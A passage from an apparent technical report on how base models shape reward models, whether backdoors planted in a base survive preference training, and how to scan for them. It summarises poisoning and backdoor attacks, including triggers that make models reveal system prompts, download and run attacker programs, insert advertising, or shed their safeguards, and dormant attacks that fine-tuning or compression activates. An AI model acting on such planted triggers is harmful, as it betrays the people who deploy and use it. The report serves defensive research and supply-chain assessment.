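The researchers also wanted to search the whole vocabulary for differences between the two base models, without choosing a word list in advance. Using the implicit reward from the first section, they could score each token by the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. But this plain log-ratio fills the top of the list with irrelevant tokens. Neither model would ever use most tokens as an answer, and the tiny probabilities of those tokens can differ by enormous ratios.

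The remedy is to multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. If p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

$$\text{MWLR} = \frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Two hypothetical tokens illustrate the effect of the weighting. One is a common answer that Gemma gives 10% of the time and Llama gives 40%. The other is a fragment of code that both models almost never produce.

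| Token | Gemma (p) | Llama (q) | Plain log-ratio | Average probability | Weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common answer | 10% | 40% | 1.39 | 25% | 0.35 |
| Code fragment | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million | 9.21 | 1 in 200 million | 0.00000005 |

The plain log-ratio ranks the code fragment as the bigger difference between the models because Llama is 10,000 times as likely to produce it, but no user would ever notice this difference. The weighted version puts the common answer ahead by a factor of about 7.5 million. It also treats the two models evenly, since swapping them only reverses the list. However, the result is no longer the implicit reward from the theory and is better understood as a list of the places where two models would visibly answer differently.

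To test whether the measure could recover a planted preference, the researchers fine-tuned the small Gemma model on 360 examples in which the answer to questions about the best thing was one of ten words, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They then compared the altered model with the original on nine held-out prompts, using eight candidate measures. With the chat template used in training, the mixture-weighted version ranked all ten planted words in its top ten. Three other measures did too, but only one of them did as well when the template didn't match. The preference was crude and the researchers knew what they were looking for, but the test shows that comparing a model with a trusted original can expose a planted preference that has no trigger.

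The measure was applied to Llama and Gemma themselves, using 85,517 tokens that their vocabularies share. The token Llama favoured most relative to Gemma was "Freedom". The token Gemma favoured second most relative to Llama was "Love", after a pair of asterisks, which Gemma uses to put its answers in bold. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion.

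The gap generally grew with model size, so choosing a larger base is unlikely to remove it. Part of that growth may come from the measure: if larger models put more of their probability on a single favourite answer, the weighted score rises even when the order of their preferences stays the same. Tokenizers also complicate the comparison because they can split words. Llama's favoured tokens include "Friend" and "Har", and "Har" is probably the start of "Harmony", a communion word.

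Pretraining may also leak into reward models in a different way. In the 2025 paper, most of the ten reward models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English, even though a word's frequency is no evidence that it is a good answer. Positive words tend to be common, which accounts for some of this. After Christian and colleagues allowed for how positive the words were, the effect remained in two of the ten models when the question was about the best thing, five when it was about the greatest thing and eight when it was about the worst thing.

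### How much preference data it takes to reduce the difference

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference training overrides what a reward model inherits from its base model. They trained reward models from the small Llama and Gemma models, using the same data and settings and making two passes through the data. This removed the confounding by size, developer and rank that had weakened the 2025 comparison. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on each copy.

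When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, a public dataset, the gap between them was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then levelled off without closing. Scores moved in the expected direction. In the Gemma-based model, they rose for agency words like "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while in the Llama-based model they rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy". By step 4,000 of 9,578, about 88% of token pairs were already in their final order in the Llama-based model, and about 93% in the Gemma-based one.

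Further runs used a second public dataset, Unified Feedback, and varied the amount of data. The amount mattered, but the source made little difference.

| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | What happened to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remained at the end of training |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Reduced |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Did not close |
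| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team with a different method | More than 630,000 | Still large |

For Llama and Gemma, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the difference. Many teams have less data than that, and the figure isn't a safe threshold for those that have more. Qwen, the third base model, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma. In the run with Skywork's data, its gap didn't narrow and may have widened.

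The last row needs careful interpretation because of how the other team trains its models. Its method keeps the base model's word-predicting layer during training and adds a penalty that preserves the model's ability to generate text. This is designed to protect what the base model knows, but it could easily protect the model's preferences too. Christian and colleagues raise this possibility and say that it needs a targeted experiment. Until someone runs one, the result is better evidence about the method than about the quantity of data. The same caution applies to the original contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom", since both of those models came from the other team.

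The training method may also matter. The experiments trained LoRA adapters rather than the full set of weights. Full training might have erased more of the base model's leanings, but the experiments don't compare the two. The curves also plot only one finished model for each combination of base model and data, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a different random seed.

Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million pairs, about 245 times as many as in the largest of these runs. Whether any difference between bases persists after that much training is an open question. The answer probably depends on what the pairs contain, because a huge collection of coding and homework answers might include very few that set independence against family. A few thousand pairs that did so might reduce the difference more than a million other pairs, but Christian and colleagues leave such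 targeted data to future work.

### From single words to trained policies

These findings come from one-word answers and may not hold for longer responses. The 54 prompts make them robust to wording, but all the prompts are versions of two questions, and a model that answers "Freedom" to one of them may not favour independence in a paragraph of advice about caring for an elderly parent. The 2025 paper also used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring sequences of two or more tokens, and the results resembled those for single tokens. However, its two- and three-token searches used just one Gemma-based reward model, so they don't show that Llama and Gemma still differ in longer answers. The range of base models is also narrow. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 all date from 2024, and newer generations of each family may favour different answers.

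The larger gap is that Christian and colleagues never trained a policy on any of these reward models. They describe the top-ten results as a meaningful difference in the behaviour of the resulting language models, but they measured only the scores. Their inference from scores to behaviour is reasonable, since a policy under a weak penalty can turn a small lead in score into a large lead in probability.

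A study published at about the same time did train policies. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, looked at the conflict between honesty and kindness. In a typical scenario, someone asks how their cake tasted, the speaker privately thinks it deserves one star out of five, and the language model must choose what the speaker would say from eight options such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a formula that psychologists had developed to explain how people choose polite remarks:

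$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

U is the overall value of a remark to the speaker. The first term measures how well the remark conveys the speaker's true opinion, the second how good it makes the listener feel, and the third how well it presents the speaker as having the right balance of honesty and kindness. The three weights ω are how much each goal counts, and the researchers estimated them from the model's choices at points throughout training.

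The researchers trained eight policies, one for each combination of two base models (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1), two preference datasets and two training methods. The weights these policies gave to being informative and to the listener's feelings changed most in the first quarter of training. A dataset that emphasised harmlessness produced policies that put more weight on the listener's feelings. But Qwen-based policies put more weight on being informative than Llama-based ones throughout training, regardless of dataset or method. The reward models showed the same pattern of rapid early change followed by a persistent difference.

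The resemblance gives some support to the general claim that base models have a lasting effect, but the two studies changed different parts of the system. Murthy and colleagues varied the base model of the policy. Half of their policies learned from a reward model, which was always ArmoRM, built on Llama 3. Their experiment therefore can't show that a preference passes from a base model into a reward model and then into a policy.

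One result does suggest that the scorer had some influence. The researchers also estimated the balance between honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to project, where 1 means pure honesty. In the four runs that used ArmoRM, this value ended near 0.7 for both bases. In the four runs without a separate reward model, it went almost to 1 for the Qwen-based policies and stayed lower for the Llama-based ones. One would expect a shared scorer to make different policies more alike in this way, but a single parameter in short runs is weak evidence.

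*Value Drifts* (2025), however, found that preference training on two popular datasets hardly changed the positions language models take on topics such as abortion, even when the policy learned from a separate reward model. The earlier training stage, in which models imitate example answers, had already fixed those positions. If ordinary preference training changes them so little, a modest bias in the reward model may also have little effect on them. To settle this, researchers could train the same policy twice, using two reward models that differ only in their base, and compare the values of the resulting policies.

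### The base model also affects accuracy

Most teams choose a base model for accuracy, and the choice affects accuracy substantially. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) noted in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* that half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 used some version of Llama 3. To see whether this habit was justified, they trained reward models from 40 chat models, with up to about 10 billion parameters, on the same small preference dataset. Within each size group, the best base beat the Llama model by a relative 3% to 14%. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 were consistently better.

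The base model's stage of training matters even more. The same researchers compared reward models built on several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The one built on the version with only pretraining scored 72.9 on RewardBench. The one built on Tulu 3 SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama further on example answers, scored 84.2. Reward models built on the institute's later versions scored 81.6 after preference training and 80.2 after reinforcement learning was added. So the most finished chat model isn't necessarily the best starting point for a reward model. Choosing Tulu also adds the Allen Institute to the supply chain alongside Meta, and the inventory should list both.

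Published benchmark results are a limited guide to choosing a base model. Across the 40 models, scores on several standard tests had correlations above 0.8 with reward model accuracy, but the top models on a given test often did not make the best reward models. A formula combining two coding tests, a toxic language test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters identified more of the best base models. It works well enough to shorten a list of candidates.

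In *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to the original benchmark, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that a base model's skills tend to carry over to reward models built on it. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 were better at judging mathematics than ones built on Llama models ten times the size. Overall, though, Llama 3.1 did well in their tests, in contrast to the results of Ahrabian and colleagues. The two groups used different preference data and benchmarks, which probably explains the disagreement. A team therefore shouldn't expect either ranking to hold for its own data.

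Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu 3 policy to see how benchmark accuracy relates to usefulness in training. Reward models from the policy's own lineage with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Those built on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 produced markedly worse policies, even though some had higher benchmark scores and that model and Tulu descend from the same pretrained Llama. The researchers advise teams to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. Part of the advantage of a shared lineage may come from familiarity, since *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may favour the style of familiar models.

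This advice has a drawback that accuracy figures don't measure. If the reward model and the policy share a base, they probably share its leanings. The usual penalty for drifting from the policy's starting behaviour doesn't correct leanings they share. A fault planted in the base would also be in both models. The 17 training runs measured skills such as mathematics and coding, so they can't be used to estimate the size of this problem.

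### What to compare when choosing a base

Suppose the team from the previous section, which wants a scorer for a customer-support assistant, has three candidate base models that look equally good on public benchmarks. It could train a small reward model from each, using the same few thousand pairs of its own data, and compare their accuracy on pairs it has held back. If the policy already exists, one candidate should come from the policy's lineage and another from a different family for comparison.

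Comparing the candidate base models' leanings before reward model training takes little compute. A language model computes the probabilities of all next tokens at once, so 54 prompts need only 54 runs per model. The same search on a finished Llama-based reward model would take almost 7 million runs, because it has to score each token separately. When Christian and colleagues used all 54 prompts, they saved compute by scoring only the words on their lists, and a team can do the same.

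The prompts and words should come from the product. For customer support, a question about what matters most when a customer wants to cancel is more informative than a general one about the greatest thing ever. One base model might lean towards "choice" and another towards "loyalty". A reward model that inherited the leaning towards "loyalty" might reward replies that talk customers into staying. The team can't know this from one-word answers, but it would know which full-length replies to write for later tests.

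Multiple-choice questionnaires are a shortcut that doesn't work with every candidate base model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) put such questions to three models that had only been through pretraining. Because they hadn't been taught the answer format, the models picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, whatever it said. A team that took those answers at face value would be measuring the order of the options.

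After the small training runs, the team can score the same words again at several checkpoints. If the scores of two candidate base models start far apart and are still converging when the data runs out, more pairs may help. If the gap has levelled off, as it did with 77,000 pairs from Skywork, more of the same data probably won't close it, and the team should look for pairs that address the difference directly or choose the base whose leaning it prefers.

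These comparisons are all between models, and no base is neutral, so close agreement among the candidates is weak evidence that they reward what people want. Christian and colleagues compared their ten reward models with a website where 12,515 people had ranked thousands of things, people and ideas by choosing between pairs. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between two reward models, but only 0.29 between a reward model and the people. The website's visitors weren't a representative sample, and a support team's own customers would be a better standard for that team. A few hundred of those customers' choices between pairs of replies would show which candidate comes closest to what they want.

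## Whether a planted backdoor survives reward model training

Training a reward model on carefully checked preference data may not remove a backdoor planted in its base model. Experiments on language and image models show that simple backdoors often fade under clean training, but attackers can build some that survive it and others that it activates. A literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that carries a backdoored base model through the training of an ordinary, single-number reward model, so anyone assessing one has to reason from these related cases.

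### How backdoors get into base models

The publisher of a base model can plant a backdoor in it by editing the weights or by training it on examples that pair a trigger with an unwanted behaviour. A supplier of training data can plant one without access to the model. Pretraining is the stage most exposed to poisoned data, because developers gather much of the text from the public web, where anyone can post documents.

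Attackers don't seem to need more poisoned documents as the training data grows. Earlier research assumed that they control a fixed percentage of the pretraining text, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. In every case, 250 poisoned documents compromised the model to a similar degree, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many base models are now far bigger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure to them is an extrapolation.

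### Why clean training might remove a backdoor or leave it alone

A backdoor has no compartment of its own in a model. It consists of weights that also do ordinary work, so training that changes those weights can damage it. The damage depends on the direction of the change. Let g_c be the gradient of the penalty on clean data, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises that penalty fastest. Let L_b measure how badly the model performs the planted behaviour, with gradient g_b. Training takes small steps of size η against g_c, and each step changes L_b by about

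$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta \, (g_b \cdot g_c)$$

If the gradients of the clean training loss and the backdoor loss L_b point in opposite directions, clean training raises L_b and erases the backdoor. If they point in the same direction, clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, a small training step barely affects it.

Clean data rarely contains the trigger, so hardly any example directly penalises the planted behaviour, and any damage to the backdoor is a side effect. The training signal also weakens as the reward model improves. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gradient from each pair is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the answer people preferred. This factor falls from 0.5 when P is 50% to 0.05 when P is 95%. A reward model that quickly learns to tell good answers from bad ones will change its weights very little after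 that, including any that hold a backdoor.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two backdoors that initially worked every time. They measured how closely each backdoor's gradient matched the clean task's gradient, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The ordinary backdoor scored 0.20, and its success rate fell to 70% after clean training. The other, which they designed to match closely, scored 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

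The comparison only imperfectly fits the idea that alignment protects a backdoor. Since 0.20 is still positive, the formula predicts that the ordinary backdoor should have become slightly stronger. But the formula describes a single small step, and the researchers took their gradients at one layer, so neither the formula nor the gradients reliably predict the effect of a whole training run.

### Backdoors that faded and backdoors that lasted

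In their main experiment, Cui and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls a language model only until its release. The task was to classify the sentiment of a text as positive or negative, and the planted behaviour was a fixed refusal to answer. The user first trained the model on clean examples of the same task, then on programming and mathematics problems. The table gives the attack success rate at release and after each round of training.

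| Type of backdoor | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | 100% → 70% → 10% | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
| Direct edit to the weights | 69% → 48% → 51% | 53% → 54% → 52% | 49% → 53% → 55% |
| P-Trojan, designed to last | 100% → 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

The assumption that clean training washes out a backdoor held up well for the simple trigger, but P-Trojan, the researchers' own attack, hardly changed. The backdoor made by editing weights never worked more than about 70% of the time, but clean training barely weakened it. A fourth method, which optimised the trigger for immediate success rather than persistence, fell from a 100% success rate to 4% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, then rose to 17% during the second round of training, so a low success rate after one round may not stay low.

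P-Trojan's near-perfect figures depend on the user mixing clean sentiment examples back into the second round, a common way to keep a model from forgetting an earlier skill. Without those examples, P-Trojan's success rate on the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%. That figure is probably more relevant here, because a team training a reward model would seldom include examples of the task an attacker had chosen. It is still much too high for clean training to count as a remedy. All three models are small, though, and the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work on an 8-billion-parameter base.

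A backdoor can also weaken considerably without disappearing. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who supplies part of the fine-tuning data and uses input length as the trigger, so no suspicious word appears. In one test, the researchers used programming tasks to plant a backdoor that made the model reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions. They then trained the model to sort news stories by topic, which reduced the attack's success rate to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of news stories correctly, against 91.68% for a model trained from a clean base, so a user who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

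*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of further training removing a backdoor. The researchers used Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, and assumed an attacker who controlled the fine-tuning data. A particular request made the model write code containing the attacker's cryptographic key, and the strongest version of the backdoor reproduced all 100 of the key's random characters. After further training on clean data, not one character of the key appeared in the model's answers.

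Lin and colleagues contrast this with 2024 research by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors survived safety training. They point out that their test was stricter, because they looked for the exact key, while Hubinger and colleagues counted any response with a short hostile phrase or vulnerable code. They also argue that their backdoor was unlike anything in the later clean data, which agrees with Cui and colleagues' finding that P-Trojan lasted best when later training included the task it was attached to. Lin and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data, whereas a reward model usually gets one, and kept the best of the versions saved every ten passes.

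### A backdoor carried through preference training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies the situation closest to a reward model's, because its clean training included a stage on human preference pairs. The researchers pretrained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. The attacker controlled 0.1% of that text and nothing else. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program on the user's computer.

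The researchers then put each model through three clean stages: fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation on a public dataset of human preferences, and reinforcement learning. They tested two triggers, a rare string and a piece of ordinary text that might appear in a user's request. In the largest model, the success rates after the three stages were 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% with the ordinary text, and 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% with the rare string. Preference training made almost no difference to either rate.

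These figures count a prompt as a success if the model misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts. A reward model normally scores a response once, so the rate per attempt is a better comparison. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a rate p per attempt would give

$$1-(1-p)^{32} = 0.927, \qquad p \approx 0.08$$

The average rate per attempt is at least this 8%, but it could be much higher if some prompts worked nearly every time. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.35% for the rare string.

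The backdoor's success rate rose steeply with model size. With the ordinary trigger, it ended at 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. If so, most other persistence experiments, which use small models, may underestimate how well backdoors survive in a base model of the usual size.

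The backdoor's success rate was also low right after pretraining and jumped after the first clean training stage, because the model had to learn the conversation format before it could act on the planted association. A team that tests only the raw pretrained model could easily miss such a backdoor. Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal it either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

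Reinforcement learning on clean data is no more reliable at removing backdoors. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), it left one backdoor almost unchanged, at 94.8% before and 96.2% after. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that it can strengthen dormant backdoors.

### Behaviours that appear only after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is assumed to remove backdoors, can activate some of them instead. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called FAB, in which the attacker simulates the user's fine-tuning before release and adjusts the weights so that the model behaves normally as published but misbehaves after further training. The user's own fine-tuning acts as the trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to know what data the user will choose or do anything after release.

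One version inserted advertising into answers. A compromised copy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, did this 0.3% of the time before fine-tuning. The researchers then trained copies of it on four clean datasets, using about 64,000 examples each time. The rate rose to 47.2% with programming data, 65.3% with mathematics and 43.8% with medical questions, but only to 0.6% with general instructions and answers. Gloaguen and colleagues say the behaviour activates if it doesn't conflict with the user's training, and normal answers to general requests probably do conflict with advertising.

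Another version removed a model's safeguards against harmful requests. A compromised Llama model with 3 billion parameters complied with 3.1% of such requests before fine-tuning and with 55.5% to 94.7% afterwards, depending on the dataset. The genuine Llama model's compliance also rose, from 4.4% to between 11.0% and 42.7%. A user who noticed the change in the compromised model could mistake it for this known side effect of fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues report that direct preference optimisation can also activate FAB, so training on preference pairs does not by itself protect against it.

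FAB has one weakness for an attacker. Once active, the behaviour appears on ordinary prompts, so tests can catch it in the finished model, though not in the original download, where it is not yet active.

The choice of clean data can determine whether a dormant behaviour activates at all. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, built an attack that activates when a user compresses a model or merges it with another. They hadn't designed it to respond to fine-tuning, but they tested that too, on Llama 3.1 8B. One compromised copy was meant to mention a fast-food brand in its answers, and another was meant to switch to Chinese when a trigger appeared. Both behaved almost entirely normally before fine-tuning.

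| Training steps | Brand mention, programming data | Brand mention, Wikipedia text | Language switch, programming data | Language switch, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 71% | 5% | 93% |
| 200 | 0% | 73% | 14% | 94% |
| 400 | 0% | 69% | 0% | 95% |
| 1,500 | 0% | 46% | 0% | 88% |

A team would have concluded that clean training is safe if it had used the programming data, and unsafe if it had used the Wikipedia text. Zhan and colleagues do not establish what kind of data activates the attack. The programming dataset consists of requests with normal answers, so training on it may have reinforced proper behaviour, while the Wikipedia text contains no requests. That can't be the full explanation, because the same programming dataset did activate FAB's advertising.

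*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., November 2026) demonstrated a similar attack on vision encoders, which image-based reward models reuse. The attacker controls the encoder before release, expects a certain type of task and has a small dataset resembling the user's. In one test, the user trained every layer of the encoder to classify satellite images. The trigger worked on 0.01% of images before that training and on 87% afterwards. The highest rate in any test was 97%.

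The attack still worked when the user's satellite images came from a different collection than the attacker's. The trigger changed the classification to the attacker's choice for 87% of eligible images with one type of encoder and for 49% with CLIP, the encoder family that many image reward models use. However, the attack failed when the tasks differed more, even though both involved recognizing digits. When the attacker prepared the backdoor on photographs of house numbers, the trigger changed about 45% of classifications on images of the same kind, but only 0.04% after the user had trained the encoder on handwritten digits.

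### What changes when the output is a score

Most of these experiments measured what a model wrote or which category it chose. An ordinary reward model only produces a score, so a planted behaviour that consists of writing certain words has lost its outlet. The trigger can still alter the hidden state that feeds the new scoring layer. If h is the hidden state, w the new layer's weights and d the change that the trigger causes, then

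$$r = w \cdot h, \qquad r_{\text{triggered}} - r = w \cdot d$$

The team trains w after the attacker has finished, so the attacker can't know it in advance. If the trigger shifted the hidden state in a random direction d, it would have little effect on the score. In a hidden state with 4,096 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in magnitude, so the trigger would change the score by less than 2% as much as an equally large shift along w. It would also be as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

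Real hidden states, however, unlike random ones, represent features such as politeness, refusal and factual error, and a scoring layer learns to use these features. A backdoor that makes the base model represent a bad answer as a good one could therefore carry over to the score. The inherited preferences that Christian and colleagues found must have reached the scores the same way. Jin and colleagues' attacker needed to predict only the general type of task, which an attacker can do for a reward model because every team trains it to score good answers higher.

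Partial survival is also more serious when the output is a number, because any remaining shift in the score can influence the policy. Suppose a backdoor would have added 5 points to a response's score and clean training removes 90% of that effect. The remaining 0.5 points match the bias in the first section's example, which raised a response's share from 50% to 88%.

Measurements of written answers can also understate what a model has learned to prefer. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) includes an experiment with direct preference optimisation in which a tenth of the preference pairs were poisoned. A Qwen model gave the planted response a higher probability than the alternative in 1.3% of cases before training and 99.6% afterwards, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers the model wrote. A scorer compares responses, so it would have expressed nearly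 all of the planted preference. Because the poison was in the preference data, the experiment bears on how a planted preference is expressed but doesn't test whether one survives clean training.

Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the type of scorer. A judge keeps its original output layer, so the experiments on language models apply to it fairly directly. An off-the-shelf judge used with suitable instructions gets no clean training that could remove a backdoor. An implicit reward is computed from the ratio of a response's probability after preference training to its probability before, so a backdoor that raises both by the same factor cancels out. This protection works only to the extent that preference training leaves the backdoor unchanged, as it nearly did in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

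### Adapters, frozen layers and small datasets

When a team trains a reward model with a LoRA adapter, the backdoor stays in the original weights, and the adapter can only counteract it. Lin and colleagues' experiments show that LoRA training can suppress a planted output. But Jin and colleagues' attack still succeeded 55% of the time in a single LoRA run that updated only 2.5% of the encoder's parameters. The two experiments differ too much in design to show whether adapters counteract backdoors better or worse than full training does.

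Teams often compress the base model to save memory before they add an adapter. Compression can activate a dormant behaviour before preference training begins. When Zhan and colleagues compressed their compromised Llama model to NF4, a common 4-bit format, it mentioned the fast-food brand in 97% of its answers, up from 1%.

Freezing layers has a clearer effect, as it tends to protect a backdoor. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, P-Trojan's success rate stayed at 100% when the user froze part of the model, instead of falling to 67%. Jin and colleagues cite an older attack on image models whose success rate dropped from 99% to 0% when the user trained all the layers. An ordinary backdoor in the frozen encoder of an image reward model would likewise remain intact. A dormant backdoor that needs the encoder's weights to change might never activate, although Jin and colleagues didn't test that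 case.

Training on a small dataset has less time to remove a backdoor, but it can still activate one. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, brand mentions reached 71% after 100 steps of 32 examples each, or 3,200 examples. The customer-support team in the earlier examples has a few thousand preference pairs, which could be too few to remove a backdoor but enough to activate a dormant one.

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), LoRA training on only 1,000 pairs that favoured harmful medical or financial advice gave reward models a preference for harm that extended to general questions. Language models trained on the same pairs shifted less. A similar number of pairs that favour good advice might therefore undo a planted preference, provided they deal with the right subject, but the team can't choose that subject without knowing what the attacker planted.

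The clean pairs will almost never contain a rare trigger string, but they will contain a length trigger, since every preference dataset includes long responses. The correct labels on those pairs would work against the backdoor. Wen and colleagues tested a version of this by adding 100 correctly labelled examples of the triggering length to the data that planted the backdoor. The attack's success rate fell to 78% when the trigger was one exact length, but stayed at 95% when it was any length above a threshold. A hundred contradicting examples therefore aren't always enough to remove a backdoor, though a full preference dataset would supply far more of them.

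The inherited preferences described in the previous section are the best evidence from reward models themselves on whether a backdoor would survive. They were active on ordinary prompts, where clean pairs could correct them, but training on 77,000 pairs didn't remove them. A hidden backdoor would receive even less correction. But it might be more fragile, because pretraining reinforces a model's ordinary preferences across billions of sentences, while a planted association may rest on a few hundred examples. Cui and colleagues' simple trigger stopped working entirely in one model after a single round of clean training.

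Preference training would probably weaken some crude backdoors, especially those that depend on exact wording. Teams shouldn't rely on it against an attacker who expected it, or take good accuracy after training as a sign that it disabled a backdoor.

### How to test the question directly

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. A researcher could plant a harmless backdoor in a small base model, keep a clean copy, and train a reward model from each with the same preference pairs. The effect that survives is

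$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[r_p(x, y_t) - r_p(x, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r_c(x, y_t) - r_c(x, y)\big]$$

Here r_p is the reward model with the planted backdoor, r_c is the clean one, y is a response to prompt x, and y_t is the same response with the trigger added. The second term is necessary because an odd phrase can change even a clean model's score. Reward models also score on different scales, so each difference should first be divided by that model's average gap between preferred and rejected responses.

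If the trigger is in the prompt, the researcher should compare the gap between two responses' scores with and without the trigger, since a trigger that shifts both scores equally leaves the gap unchanged. Repeating the test with more data, with full training instead of an adapter, and with larger models would show which of these changes affects the result.

A team could run a small test by planting a backdoor in a base model and putting the model through its own training pipeline. If the backdoor survived, the team would know that it can't rely on its preference data to clean a base model. If the backdoor vanished, the team would know only that this particular one faded, because others can survive the same training. Cui and colleagues' simple trigger ended at 0% and P-Trojan at 100% after the same clean training on the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

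## Scanning a base model for backdoors before using it

A team can't rely on preference training to remove a planted backdoor, so it has good reason to look for one before building a reward model. Trying triggers one by one is impractical. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and testing a million of them every second would take 66 years. The team would also have to recognise the planted behaviour when it appeared.

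Scanning methods shorten the search for a backdoor by using something the checker already has, such as the ability to run the model, a trusted reference model, or some idea of which harmful behaviour to look for. A few methods read the suspect model's weights without running it.

In the customer-support example, the base model is a natural reference for judging the adapter that a stranger trained for it, but the team has no earlier, trusted version of the base model to compare it with.

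### Running the model: Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs only the model's files and the ability to run it. It exploits the tendency of a language model to memorise the examples that planted its backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model makes one up, and a poisoned model often reproduces a poisoned training example, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word.
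2. **Isolate candidate strings.** It groups similar outputs, finds short runs of characters that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model's processing changes.
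4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten most suspicious pieces, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step has three parts:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

A low L is suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ are constants. Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another and the rest of the prompt draws little on them, which lowers the first term of L.

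Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. It is 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely, and 0.17 when one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. A trigger that forces a fixed response causes a similar drop. The divergence term falls when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.

In the main test, the planted behaviour was to repeat a hostile sentence. The scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%), which had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In a harder test, where the trigger made the model write insecure code, the scanner caught five of six. When it missed a model, either the second step had failed to isolate the trigger or the third had ranked the trigger below the top ten.

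The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because fragments of it often set off the backdoor behaviour. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

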